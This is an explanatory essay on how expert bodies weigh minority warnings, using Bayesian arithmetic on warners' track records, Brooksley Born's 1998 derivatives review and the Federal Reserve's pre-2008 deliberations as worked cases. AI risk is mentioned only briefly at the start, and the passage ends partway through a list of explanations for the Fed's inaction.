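# How expert communities discount minority warnings, and how to weigh dissent about AI risk

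## Minority warnings and when it is reasonable to discount them

A minority warning is a claim of serious danger that a few people make against the prevailing view of the body competent to judge it, such as a central bank's policy committee, a safety agency or an academic profession. The usual example is the 2008 financial crisis, when losses on American home loans set off a worldwide banking panic. Some regulators and economists had pointed to the dangers years earlier, but the institutions they addressed did little. Artificial intelligence now presents the same problem, except that the outcome is not yet known. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Others think this fear is misplaced, and people disagree even about which group is the minority.

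Dissent is open disagreement with the consensus, and a warning is one form of it. The consensus is the view that most members of an expert body hold or act on, whether or not each of them has examined it. Dissent can also be reassuring, as when an economist tells a frightened committee that there is no bubble. Contrarianism is the habit of disagreeing with the prevailing view whatever the evidence. A contrarian is sometimes right, and in a single case may look just like a careful dissenter.

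Discounting a warning means giving it less weight because of who makes it, where it comes from or how poorly it fits current concerns. Rejecting it on the merits means answering its argument. Suppose an official at a central bank receives a memo arguing that house prices are 20% above what rents can justify. If her staff redo the calculation and find that the author used the wrong rent figures, she can reject the memo on the merits. She is discounting it if she puts it aside because the author sends a similar one every spring or has no economics degree, or because the next meeting is about inflation.

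An official who investigated every alarm would have no time for other work, so some discounting is unavoidable. In *Conformity and Dissent*, Sunstein (2002) grants that following the majority is also often sensible, because other people's actions and statements carry information. But he worries that people who follow others don't share what they themselves know, so others can't learn from it.

### What a warning is worth

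A listener who has not examined the argument should weigh a warning by how common the danger is and by how much more often this warner speaks up when the danger is real than when it is not.

The first is the base rate. *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2010) reports that a country has a banking crisis about once every 20 to 25 years, a chance of 4 to 5% a year. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) found a rate of 4.0% across 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. At a rate of 5%, a warner who speaks up before 60% of crises, and also mistakenly in 10% of the years when no crisis is coming, would have the following tally over 1,000 years.

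| | Crisis coming | No crisis coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner speaks up | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Warner stays silent | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 warnings, 30 come before a crisis, so a warning raises the chance of a crisis from 5% to 24% (30/125).

The calculation is faster with odds. Before any warning, the odds of a crisis are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A warning is 6 times as likely when the danger is real (60%) as when it is not (10%), and this 6 is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by 6 gives 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6/25, or 24% again.

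A warner who predicts a crisis every year speaks up before 100% of crises and in 100% of quiet years. His ratio is therefore 1, and his warning leaves the chance of a crisis at 5%, even though he has predicted every crisis on record. The first warner, unlike this one, is sometimes silent, which lowers the chance to 20 in 875, or about 2%.

At a 24% chance of a crisis, about three warnings in four are false alarms, and an official who has seen several in a row may feel entitled to stop listening. But the decision also depends on how much a crisis costs. The Basel Committee's median estimate of the cumulative cost of a banking crisis, including lasting damage, is about 60% of one year's output. The expected loss is therefore 3% of a year's output at a 5% chance and more than 14% at a 24% chance, which justifies spending a good deal on precaution. Greenwood and colleagues similarly conclude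 from their own data that doing nothing makes sense only if false alarms cost far more, relative to missed crises, than seems plausible.

They also give real figures to compare with the invented ones, using a rule as the warner. A country enters the "red zone" when business debt has grown unusually fast over three years (the top fifth of all cases) and share prices have also risen fast (the top third), or when the same is true of household debt and house prices. A red-zone reading occurred in the three years before 64% of crises, but also in the three years before 21.3% of the years in which no crisis began. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, half that of the imaginary warner. With looser thresholds, the rule caught 82% of crises but also went off before 59% of the crisis-free years, for a ratio of about 1.4. If the thresholds were loose enough, the rule would go off every year and the ratio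 would fall to 1.

The red zone also shows that a base rate can change. Once a country has had a household boom of this kind, its chance of a crisis in the next year is about 14%. A warning from someone with a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise that to nearly 50%, provided that he knows something beyond the debt and price figures, which the 14% already reflects.

Independence also matters when several people agree. Two warners with a ratio of 6 each raise a 5% chance to about 65% if they reached their views independently. If the second simply adopted the view in the first one's newspaper column, the chance rises only to 24%, as it would with one warner. The same applies to reassurance. A thousand economists who found the mortgage market sound would be strong evidence if each had examined it, but only about as strong as a dozen if they had all trusted the same dozen colleagues.

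This arithmetic is limited because it uses only the fact that someone gave a warning, not the content of the warning. That is reasonable when nobody has time to examine the argument. But if a man who warns every year produces loan files in which half the incomes are invented, the files have their own likelihood ratio, and his bad record has little bearing on it. Continuing to discount his warning at that point is a mistake, even if the discount was right for his earlier ones.

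### Selection by outcome

The table also shows the problem with studying warnings by starting from a disaster. If we keep only the 50 crisis years and drop the other 950, the man who always warns scores 50 out of 50 and the useful warner scores 30. Choosing cases because the warning came true is called selection by outcome, and it hides the similar warnings that failed.

Judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes can favor those who exaggerate. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with a simulation of 10,000 random draws. One forecaster had the best possible information about each draw. The other, whom they called the extremist, had the same information but deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast, a huge error when most outcomes fall between −2 and 2. Across all draws, the first forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by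 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the first forecaster missed by 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16.

Journalists and courts often judge forecasters in this way. Lerch and colleagues note that after the 2008 financial crisis, people credited the economists who had predicted it with superior forecasting ability. They also describe what followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. Prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public, and a court convicted six scientists in 2012 before higher judges cleared them. Forecasters who expect to be judged this way have good reason to issue warnings even when they think a disaster is unlikely.

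A history of warnings that begins with the 2008 crisis is biased toward the dissenters. It includes the people who were right about that event but leaves out those who were just as sure about a crisis that never came, and the institutions that were right to ignore an alarm. Lerch and colleagues recommend selecting cases by the forecast and then checking what followed. Greenwood and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this. They count 170 red-zone readings, each for one country in one year, and a crisis followed within three years in 61 of them, so someone who had raised the alarm every time would have been wrong 109 times.

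Hindsight adds a second distortion. Once people know how events turned out, they misremember what they had expected. Psychologists have replicated this finding many times, according to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*. A warning that looked like one worry among forty in 2005 now looks like the only one.

None of this excuses the institutions. Greenwood and colleagues quote the three leading American policymakers of the crisis (Hank Paulson and Timothy Geithner, both Treasury secretaries, and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve) to show that all three regarded it as unpredictable. Yet the United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and the red zone still predicts crises when the researchers use only data from before 2008. They estimate that the chance of an American crisis within three years had reached 51% by 2006. Nobody had that figure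 at the time, but the debt and price data behind it were available.

### The 2008 crisis in brief

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a poor credit history. During the boom, lenders made these loans on ever looser terms. Some had low "teaser" rates that later jumped, and so-called NINJA loans went to people with no income, no job and no assets. Many lenders could be careless because they sold the loans for securitisation, in which a bank bundles thousands of loans and sells investors securities paid from the borrowers' repayments. Securitisation spreads the risk of the loans but can also hide it.

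The bank then divided each bundle into slices that took losses in order. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015), a study of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) before the crisis, gives typical proportions. The bottom slice, about 3% of the bundle, took the first losses, and a middle slice of 15 to 20% took the next. The top slice, about 80%, was untouched until losses reached a fifth of the bundle. The credit rating agencies thought that extremely unlikely and typically graded the top slice AAA.

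The lower slices were harder to sell, so banks pooled those from many bundles and sliced the pool again. The result was a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, whose top slice often got a high rating as well. If the mortgages in one bundle lose 10% of their value, a bottom slice of 3% is wiped out, and a middle slice of 17% loses 7 points of its 17, or about 41%. Suppose a CDO is made of such middle slices, with the same 20% cushion under its top slice. If only a quarter of the bundles lose 10%, the CDO loses about 10% and its top slice is untouched. If they all do, the CDO loses 41% and the supposedly safe top slice loses about a quarter of its value. The top slice was therefore safe only if the bundles didn't all fail at once. The bankers' models assumed that sound loans in one region would offset losses in another, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official panel that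 reported in 2011, found that borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

Credit default swaps made the arrangement look even safer. A swap works like insurance, in that the seller pays if a given security defaults. Golub and colleagues put the face value of outstanding swaps at nearly $60 trillion at the peak. The insurance company AIG had sold a great many, so holders of mortgage securities felt protected, but a large part of the financial system depended on AIG being able to pay.

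The big investment banks also relied on leverage, which means investing with borrowed money. A firm that holds $100 of securities and has put in only $4 of its own is wiped out when their value falls 4%. The banks had put in a similarly small share of their own money, and much of their borrowing came due every morning.

It is not obvious why a fall in house prices turned all this into a panic. *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (Bernanke, 2012) pointed out that subprime loans came to well under $1 trillion by the figures available at the time, while the dot-com crash a few years earlier had destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth and brought only a short, mild recession. Bernanke argued that subprime losses were a trigger and that the real weaknesses lay elsewhere. The dot-com losses had been spread across many investors, but the mortgage losses fell on a few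 highly leveraged firms, and outsiders could not tell which ones. Lenders who had been giving these firms overnight cash against securities demanded more security for each dollar, or stopped lending. The firms had to sell assets to raise money, the sales pushed prices down, and lower prices frightened the remaining lenders. The investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed this way in March 2008. That September its larger rival Lehman Brothers failed, and the government rescued AIG.

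Bernanke was speaking as the head of an institution under heavy criticism. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission was much harsher. It called the crisis avoidable and named the Federal Reserve's failure to set prudent mortgage-lending standards as the prime example of inaction. Three of its members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, dissented, stressing that other countries also had housing bubbles and that the credit bubble reached well beyond housing.

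Bernanke's distinction matters for judging the warners because a person could be right about the trigger and have no idea of the rest. Someone who said in 2005 that American houses cost too much was predicting a fall in house prices. Far fewer people predicted that the fall would start a run on the banks' short-term funding. The Commission found that senior officials had some awareness of a housing bubble, or at least debated whether there was one, but did not recognize that its bursting could threaten the entire financial system.

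### Who gave the warnings

Many of the people who warned were insiders of some standing, although the popular version of the story has complacent insiders ignoring clear-sighted outsiders. Ellen Seidman ran the Office of Thrift Supervision, the Treasury agency that oversaw savings banks. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, quotes her telling Congress in February 2000 that her office had begun warning about subprime lending in June 1998. Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve from 1997 to 2005, said that in 2000 he had urged its chairman, Alan Greenspan, to crack down on subprime lenders. Golub and colleagues found others expressing worry in the transcripts of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings.

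Warnings also came from inside the banks. Richard Bowen, a senior vice-president at Citigroup, told his superiors that the bank was selling on defective mortgages. Black (2015), in *The Lessons Richard Bowen's FCIC Testimony Should Have Taught the Nation*, recounts this angrily and treats the sales as plain fraud. The housing blog Calculated Risk (2011), in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report*, offers weaker evidence because it relies on unnamed sources. The blogger recalls phoning regulators in 2005 and hearing that they were very concerned, and that political appointees were blocking every attempt to tighten standards.

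That makes "insiders ignored outsiders" a hypothesis to test case by case. Seidman and Gramlich had rank, access and the right credentials, yet their warnings had little effect. If outsiders' warnings had no less effect, then being an outsider explains less than people commonly suppose, and the message, the timing or the way the institutions operated must explain more.

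## Brooksley Born and the regulation of derivatives, 1998

Brooksley Born also gave her warning as an insider, and she is usually credited with foreseeing the 2008 financial crisis. From 1996 she chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator. She also sat on the President's Working Group on Financial Markets with the Treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 1998 the CFTC began to review its rules for over-the-counter derivatives, and the other three members of the group asked Congress to stop the agency.

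### Swaps and the law on futures

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of wheat. Traders buy and sell some derivatives, such as futures, on exchanges. A futures contract fixes the price of a later purchase. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate privately.

In *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, Born (1998) gave Congress the example of a company that has borrowed at a variable interest rate and fears that rates will rise. The company can enter a swap with a bank, paying a fixed rate and receiving the variable one. If the loan is $100 million, the fixed rate is 6% and market rates rise to 8%, the company pays its lender 8%, receives 8% from the bank and pays the bank 6%. Its cost stays at 6%, and the bank loses $2 million a year on the swap. Selling interest-rate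 futures would give similar protection, but on an exchange a clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if either defaults. The company with a swap depends on the bank, and if the bank fails, the company goes back to paying 8%.

The $100 million in this example is the notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. It is much larger than what they stand to lose. An industry survey put outstanding swaps and similar contracts at $28.7 trillion notional in mid-1997, and the CFTC estimated their market value at about 3% of that, or $860 billion.

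The CFTC enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, under which a futures contract is generally legal only on a regulated exchange. The Act does not define a futures contract, and a swap closely resembles one. *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, warns that the losing side of a swap might persuade a court that the deal was an illegal off-exchange future and so avoid paying.

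Congress and the regulators had worked around this question. A 1992 law let the CFTC exempt contracts without first deciding whether they were futures, and in January 1993 the agency exempted swaps that met four conditions. Both sides had to be institutions or wealthy individuals, the main terms could not be standardised, each side's creditworthiness had to matter to the deal, and the parties could not trade on anything resembling an exchange. The CFTC kept its powers against fraud and manipulation. Hawke, a Treasury under secretary, told Congress in 1998 that this arrangement had worked but was fragile.

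### The concept release

On 7 May 1998 the CFTC issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a concept release, in which an agency asks for comments before it decides whether to propose anything. Its 75 questions covered whether derivatives dealers should have to register, hold a minimum of capital, keep records, report their positions or disclose risks to customers, and whether the industry could police itself. Some questions raised the possibility of looser rules, such as allowing clearinghouses for swaps or extending the existing exemption to standardised contracts. The commissioners wrote that they had "no preconceived result in mind", that existing exemptions remained in force and that any new restriction would apply only to future deals. They voted three to one to issue the release. The dissenter, Barbara Holum, agreed that a review was appropriate but thought that some of the questions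 might not suit a private market.

The CFTC said it was asking because the market had grown quickly, less experienced users had joined it, and some swaps had become standardised, so the 1993 conditions no longer fit it well. It also noted that auditors had counted 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives, 58% of which raised concerns about how dealers had sold the contracts. Born testified that regulators had charged an affiliate of Bankers Trust with fraud, and that Merrill Lynch had agreed to pay $400 million to Orange County, California, which had gone bankrupt because of derivatives losses.

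### Three regulators against one

The same day, Treasury secretary Robert Rubin, Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve and Arthur Levitt of the SEC issued a joint statement of "grave concern". On 5 June they sent Congress a bill that would have barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps until Congress next renewed the agency's authorisation. The U.S. Treasury explained that the CFTC could still widen its exemptions but could not narrow them. The bill would also have protected certain existing contracts from legal challenge and had the Working Group study the market and report within a year.

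Born objected that the ban would leave no regulator able to act if a crisis began in the part of the market that only the CFTC oversaw. She also pointed out that the Working Group had never discussed the bill. In March, Rubin had declined a narrower study of sales practices on the group's behalf, writing that the group had no budget of its own and that each agency would decide its own role.

The House Banking Committee held a hearing on 24 July. InvestmentNews reported that its chairman, Jim Leach, accused the CFTC of a power play against rival regulators and called its concerns about fraud "overblown". That day the commissioners agreed to propose no new rules before Congress reconvened in 1999, except in an emergency. Rubin's side called this helpful but insufficient. *HR 4507*, one of the standstill bills, would have restricted the agency until the end of September 1999 at the latest. Congress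 included a temporary moratorium in its omnibus spending law that autumn, just after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, a heavy user of derivatives, nearly failed.

### What the objections answered

The objection about legal uncertainty was the most technical, and it was legally strong. Hawke argued that the CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were futures, so asking how to regulate them implied that they were. This was manageable for most swaps, because the CFTC could exempt them. But a 1982 law banned futures on most individual company shares and bonds, and the CFTC had no power to lift that ban. Swaps tied to such securities might therefore be void, including some credit derivatives (the category that covers credit default swaps). Born replied that the release changed no contract's legal status. That was true, but she also testified that any swap that was really a future and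 fell outside the exemptions was already illegal, which is unlikely to have reassured holders of standardised swaps.

Still, this was an objection to reviewing the market, and it left open whether the market was dangerous. Congress could have declared existing contracts valid and let the review go on. The three officials' own bill dealt with the contracts and the review in separate clauses.

The dispute over jurisdiction had even less to do with the substance of Born's warning. Levitt (1998), in *Concerning the Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market and Hybrid Instruments*, held that ordinary swaps were not futures and that Congress had given the CFTC power to exempt them, not to regulate them. Born answered with a 1994 letter in which the Working Group, which already included Greenspan and Levitt, had told Congress that the CFTC could always reconsider its exemptions and attach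 new conditions. Summers, then Rubin's deputy, went furthest. He said in *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry* that there was no consensus that the CFTC had authority even to "raise questions about possible regulation of this market". If Levitt was right about the law, somebody else should have examined the market, but Born could still have been right about what they would find.

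The objection that business would move abroad had some precedent. Hawke cited an industry association's testimony that CFTC proposals a decade earlier had sent large parts of the swaps business offshore. For 1998 he had only anecdotes, including one about a software company that had reportedly chosen Britain over the United States. Born said her staff had found no disruption, and she doubted that a government inquiry could upset a multi-trillion-dollar market. The objection is relevant to whether to regulate, since a rule that only moves trades to London eliminates jobs without protecting anyone. But it isn't evidence that the trades were safe, because a ruinous swap would do an American bank the same harm if it were signed in London.

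Of the arguments against Born, only the one about sophisticated parties addressed the substance of her case. Greenspan (1998), in *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, noted that the Commodity Exchange Act dated from a time when speculators tried to corner the wheat harvest, and argued that nobody can corner the supply of dollars or government bonds. He added that professional traders protected themselves by setting credit limits, taking collateral and using only dealers with a credit rating of A or better, and that a dealer who cheated them would lose its reputation. He had "no doubt" that derivatives losses would "mushroom" in the next serious downturn, but he saw no reason to question the market's underlying stability.

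Born's list of losses was a fair reply, because many of the victims were large companies that should have been able to look after themselves. Her more fundamental reply was that the law also served to control systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure brings down others. Two banks may each judge the other correctly and still endanger a third that has no say in their contract. Summers named protecting small investors and preventing manipulation as the usual reasons for regulating a market, and found that neither applied to most over-the-counter derivatives. He granted that derivatives might worsen a sudden market fall, and said the question deserved study. Greenspan was franker on television on the day of the release, saying in remarks that Born later quoted to Congress that nobody would know "how vulnerable that whole structure is until we have it really tested".

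The officials had put off the question of systemic risk without refuting Born, while Summers insisted that anyone who wanted more regulation must first prove the need for it. That standard is reasonable, but the 75 questions were a way of collecting the proof.

The opposition of three agencies was weaker evidence against Born than it looked to onlookers, because their views were not fully independent. Greenspan told the House that the Federal Reserve Board generally agreed with the Treasury, Summers credited Greenspan for his account of why governments regulate commodity markets, and Hawke and Summers passed on the same anecdotes. But Levitt's legal position had its own origin, since the SEC had put it to the CFTC in writing in January 1993.

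### The 1999 report and the 2000 Act

In late 1998, the chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversaw the CFTC, asked the Working Group for its study. The group sent its report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), to Congress that November. It recommended that Congress exclude financial derivatives between qualified parties from the Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Urges Against Derivatives Regulation*, the futures exchanges protested that their unregulated competitors were getting an unfair advantage.

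All four agencies, including the CFTC, agreed to the recommendations, but Born had left office that year and William Rainer had succeeded her. Two weeks before the recommendations, a White House economist's memo, Williams (1999), *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, reported that nearly all the differences between the agencies had been "resolved or smoothed over". The four signatures therefore can't be counted as four verdicts on Born's argument, because she was no longer there to sign or refuse.

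Summers, by then Treasury secretary, backed the resulting bill in June 2000. Congress passed it that December as part of an omnibus bill, the last measure of its session. Jickling (2003) explains in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act*, a briefing for members of Congress, that the act wrote the unregulated status of certain derivatives into law. This removed the legal risk that Hawke had described and most of the CFTC's authority to reopen the subject.

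### How far the heroic account holds

The story that Born foresaw the danger of derivatives and tried to regulate them began to form early. In November 1999, American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone* reported that she "had proposed" CFTC supervision of the market. She had not proposed any rule, and some of the questions she asked could have led to lighter rules.

Born also did not predict the 2008 financial crisis. Her agency's release raised concerns mostly about fraud, customers' losses and rules that had fallen behind the market. None of its 75 questions concerns mortgages or credit derivatives. That summer, Greenspan still counted credit derivatives among the "few, albeit growing" exceptions in a market made up mainly of interest-rate and currency contracts, and credit default swaps did not boom until the mid-2000s. But she was right, more generally, that a large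 market had become opaque, that weak firms in it could hurt others, and that it was reckless to take away a regulator's power to respond before anyone had examined the market.

People still disagree about whether regulation would have prevented the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 Act a key turning point toward the crisis, and Golub and colleagues count it among the deregulatory steps that made markets less transparent and reckless trading easier. Capital and reporting rules like those the CFTC asked about might well have limited how much credit protection AIG could sell, or at least let other firms see how much it had sold. But the CFTC would first have needed to draft a rule, defend its disputed authority in court, extend the rule to credit default swaps and apply it to an insurance company. Even then, the bad mortgages and the banks' dependence on overnight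 borrowing would have remained. Regulation seems more likely to have made the disaster at AIG smaller than to have prevented the crisis.

Some of the officials later changed their minds. Levitt said publicly in 2009 that he should have listened to Born. Gary Gensler, a senior Treasury official when the department backed the 2000 Act, became CFTC chairman in 2009. In *Statement of Gary Gensler* (2010), he told the Inquiry Commission that the regulatory system had failed and that over-the-counter derivatives needed comprehensive regulation. Greenspan conceded less. He told a House committee in October 2008 that credit default swaps had serious problems, but that the derivatives under discussion in the late 1990s had been interest-rate and currency contracts, which had worked well. That is a roughly fair description of the market in 1998, but the 2000 Act covered credit swaps by name.

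## The Federal Reserve's policy committee, 2000 to 2008

The Federal Reserve was much better placed to investigate a danger than Brooksley Born, who ran a small agency whose authority over swaps was in dispute. It employed about 500 economists and 2,500 bank supervisors, its senior officials talked regularly to bankers, and its mandate included containing systemic risk. Golub and colleagues asked how much its leaders knew about subprime lending and derivatives before 2008, and why they did so little about them. Most of the evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, because the Federal Reserve records the committee's meetings and eventually publishes the transcripts.

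### How a meeting runs

The FOMC meets eight times a year, for a day or two. The Federal Reserve's seven governors, who work in Washington, attend with the presidents of its twelve regional banks. Everyone speaks, but only twelve of the nineteen vote: the governors, the president of the New York bank and four of the other presidents in rotation.

Before each meeting, the staff sent out three documents named for the colors of their covers. The Greenbook held the staff's economic forecast, the Bluebook set out the options for interest rates, and the Beigebook collected what the regional banks had heard from local businesses. The meeting opened with staff briefings. Then, in the "go-around", each member talked for about five minutes about the economy, and the presidents of the regional banks described their regions. Finally, the members discussed the interest rate, settled the wording of a public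 statement and voted.

The committee publishes summary minutes within weeks of each meeting. Under a policy that dates from 1993, it releases the full transcript, about 200 pages, after five years. The delay lets members speak frankly about matters that could move markets if published the same day. It also meant that the public first read the 2005 discussions in January 2011, more than two years after Lehman Brothers failed.

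### What the members talked about

Golub and colleagues used text-analysis software to count words in every transcript from 2003 to 2007. Terms related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, and terms related to growth almost as often. Subprime mortgages, CDOs and credit default swaps almost never came up until 2007, when the counts jumped. They extended the count for CDOs and swaps to 2008 in a short account for VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research. It fell that year because the members had moved on from diagnosing the crisis to fighting it.

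The Federal Reserve's publications follow the same pattern. Its staff and officials published more than 1,000 speeches, testimonies and research papers a year. Only two to four a year touched on securitisation, mortgage-backed securities or subprime loans from 2002 to 2004, and only five to seven in 2005 and 2006. In 2007 more than 40 dealt with subprime lending. Some of the early publications were very good. Michael Gibson, an economist on the Washington staff, pointed out in 2004 that CDOs would do badly if many borrowers defaulted together or the economy turned down. A year later Robert Bliss and George Kaufman, in a working paper for the Chicago bank, described how derivatives could add to systemic risk.

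These counts show that the subject received little attention, but they can't show by themselves that this was unreasonable. A committee that sets interest rates will talk mostly about inflation and growth, however alert it is. The researchers also chose their keywords knowing what went wrong in 2008, a mild form of selection by outcome. Nobody has counted how often the same people discussed dangers that came to nothing, so it is hard to say whether mortgage finance got less attention than the average worry. Golub and colleagues accept that the focus on inflation was natural, but they object that the Federal Reserve was also responsible for financial stability and its leaders spent very little time on it. The content of the meetings is better evidence for this objection than the counts.

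### The housing session of June 2005

On 29 June 2005, five staff economists briefed the committee on house prices, which had been worrying the press. Their charts, in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005), begin with a set by Joshua Gallin titled "Is Housing Overvalued?", which compares house prices with rents. When prices rise faster than rents, either borrowing has become cheaper or buyers are counting on prices to keep rising. From this comparison, Gallin thought houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%.

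His colleagues were mostly calmer. Richard Peach of the New York bank said that solid fundamentals could explain the prices. Andreas Lehnert argued that rising prices had given homeowners more equity, which made their loans safer, and that mortgage insurers had unusually large reserves against losses. This was true in 2005, but circular as an answer to Gallin, because the equity would shrink if prices fell. Glenn Rudebusch of the San Francisco bank contrasted a "standard policy" of disregarding bubbles with a "bubble policy" of responding to them. He took no side, but said that a bubble could end in a broad financial crisis. John C. Williams, from the same bank, countered with simulations from the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy.

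The members disagreed too. William Poole of St. Louis hypothesized, "just for the hell of it", that houses were too cheap. Jeffrey Lacker of Richmond found plenty of plausible stories to justify the prices. Five others raised concerns but predicted quite different things.

Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta bank, gave the most vivid warning. *The FOMC Debates the Housing Bubble in 2005* (Calculated Risk, 2011) quotes his remarks at length. Prices in Miami and some other Florida cities had risen by 25 to 30% in a year. Developers in Miami were building or planning 61,000 condominiums, eight times as many as in the previous decade. Guynn passed a picture of the projects to the head of research so that he could worry too, and the other members laughed. The Atlanta bank's supervisory staff called the situation "an accident waiting to happen", but they meant a local one, in which developers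 would fail and bring down some of their lenders. They were less concerned about defaults on ordinary mortgages, and Guynn thought the excesses were probably not a systemic national risk.

Edward Gramlich, who had pressed Greenspan about subprime lenders in 2000, talked about rising foreclosures in poor neighborhoods. Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed wondered whether new and untested credit default instruments might cause complications.

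Susan Bies and Mark Olson, both governors, came closer to the real problem. Bies told the committee that adjustable-rate mortgages had gone from 16 to 50% of new loans in a year, and that private firms were securitising many of the unusual ones. A supervisor can hardly fault a bank for the risk on a loan it has sold, so Bies asked where market discipline would come from, and admitted that supervisors "haven't done a sterling job". In the extract in Salon's *Alan Greenspan's housing bubble coffee break* (2011), Olson said that half of mortgage-backed products now contained subprime loans or "alt-A" loans, a grade between prime and subprime. He said that many buyers were new to the market, including hedge funds with little experience of bad times, and that they were not charging enough for the risk. He thought they might be the last to recognize it.

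Guynn and Minehan had no vote at this meeting, but the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005) list Bies, Gramlich and Olson as full members. None of the five seems to have pressed the matter far. The committee discussed using bank supervision against risky lending at some length, but largely dismissed the idea as undesirable or unnecessary. Michael Moskow of Chicago said he found the briefings comforting, and Minehan agreed. By the end of the second day Bies herself was "not overly concerned", because banks were making record profits and had "a huge cushion" of capital.

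The committee heard Gallin's argument about house prices and several replies, and mostly preferred the replies. It rejected the argument on its merits, even if it judged them badly. By contrast, none of the briefings seems to have answered the point Bies and Olson raised about who would end up holding the losses.

People often remember the 2005 meetings for a coffee break. Calculated Risk's extract from Guynn's speech ends with Greenspan saying "Let's take a break for coffee", but an ellipsis separates the two. Salon called this a wry cut-and-paste but still wondered whether it was the most economically damaging coffee break ever. Golub and colleagues describe a real instance that September, when Greenspan asked "shall we break for coffee?" as soon as Bies had finished asking about the new over-the-counter markets for mortgage securities. Her questions seem to have gone unanswered.

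She tried again in December 2006, under Ben Bernanke. Investors in mortgage securities and CDOs were telling her that the loans of the past few years were much riskier than people had realized, and she expected "noise" in some of the riskier deals. Sandra Pianalto of Cleveland had also grown more worried, but about the effect of falling house prices on consumers. Several members replied that housing and car-making were in trouble but the rest of the economy was doing well. Bernanke summed up the same way, putting the weak part at about 15% of the economy and the healthy part at 85%. This was a reasonable measure of output, but it left out the banks, which lent to the healthy 85% and also owned securities that depended on the other 15%.

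### Long-Term Capital Management

The committee had already seen a crisis spread through lenders in this way. In 1998, Greenspan told Congress that professional traders protected themselves with credit limits and collateral. Two months later, on 29 September, he and his colleagues met to discuss a firm whose lenders had badly misjudged it.

Nobel-winning finance theorists and a former Federal Reserve governor started the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. It looked for small gaps between prices that past evidence suggested would close. Each gap was worth very little, so the fund borrowed enormous sums to profit from it. When Russia's debt crisis unsettled markets in 1998, the gaps stayed open, and the fund did not have enough money to wait for them to close. Peter Fisher, who managed the Federal Reserve's dealings in the markets, reported that LTCM had pledged essentially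 all its assets, $125 billion, for short-term loans. It had another $1.45 trillion in positions off its balance sheet, mostly swaps. Fisher put the leverage on these at 100 or 200 to 1 but said he didn't know how to calculate it.

More than fifteen institutions in several countries had very large positions with the hedge fund LTCM. William McDonough, then president of the New York Fed, told the committee that the fund's collapse would have caused chaos in markets around the world and that nobody could estimate the damage. His staff had therefore brokered a rescue by a group of banks, which gave the fund time to wind down its positions.

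Greenspan could understand one bank misjudging LTCM but called the whole list of lenders "just mind boggling". Alice Rivlin, the vice chair, asked how many more LTCMs there were, and McDonough said there had to be "little versions". Laurence Meyer, a governor, wanted the Federal Reserve to study the episode and complained that reporters had known more about the fund than he did.

After one further conference call, the committee almost stopped discussing LTCM. Golub and colleagues found two mentions of it, both in passing, in the 64 regular meetings from 1999 to 2006. Of the 14,253 documents that the Federal Reserve published between 1998 and 2008, twelve mention it. These counts are stronger evidence than the count for subprime loans, because the members had said during the crisis that LTCM mattered. The counts don't prove that they had forgotten it, and the rescue may have persuaded some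 of them that the system could cope. But a lesson the committee rarely discussed is unlikely to have had much influence on policy, and the LTCM crisis closely resembled the one in 2008. Both involved high leverage, private contracts that outsiders couldn't see, and lenders who had not asked how much a borrower owed to everyone else.

### Four explanations

Golub and colleagues test four explanations for the lack of concern. The first is capture, meaning that regulators take the side of the firms they regulate. They found no evidence of the crude kind, which works through bribes or the promise of a well-paid job later, though they say this is hardly surprising in documents written for eventual publication. They think a subtler kind is more plausible but very hard to prove. In this kind, regulators come to think like bankers because the two groups have similar training and spend time together.

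The second explanation is Greenspan's free-market ideology, which he acknowledged to Congress in 2008. Golub and colleagues think this is too simple. His former colleagues describe him as flexible, the committee argued at length about whether there was a bubble, and in May 2005 he himself warned that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could cause losses across the market. Golub and colleagues instead find that the committee shared a set of assumptions: that monetary policy should concentrate on inflation, that investors' self-interest controls risk better and more cheaply than regulation, and that a central bank can clean up after a bubble has burst.

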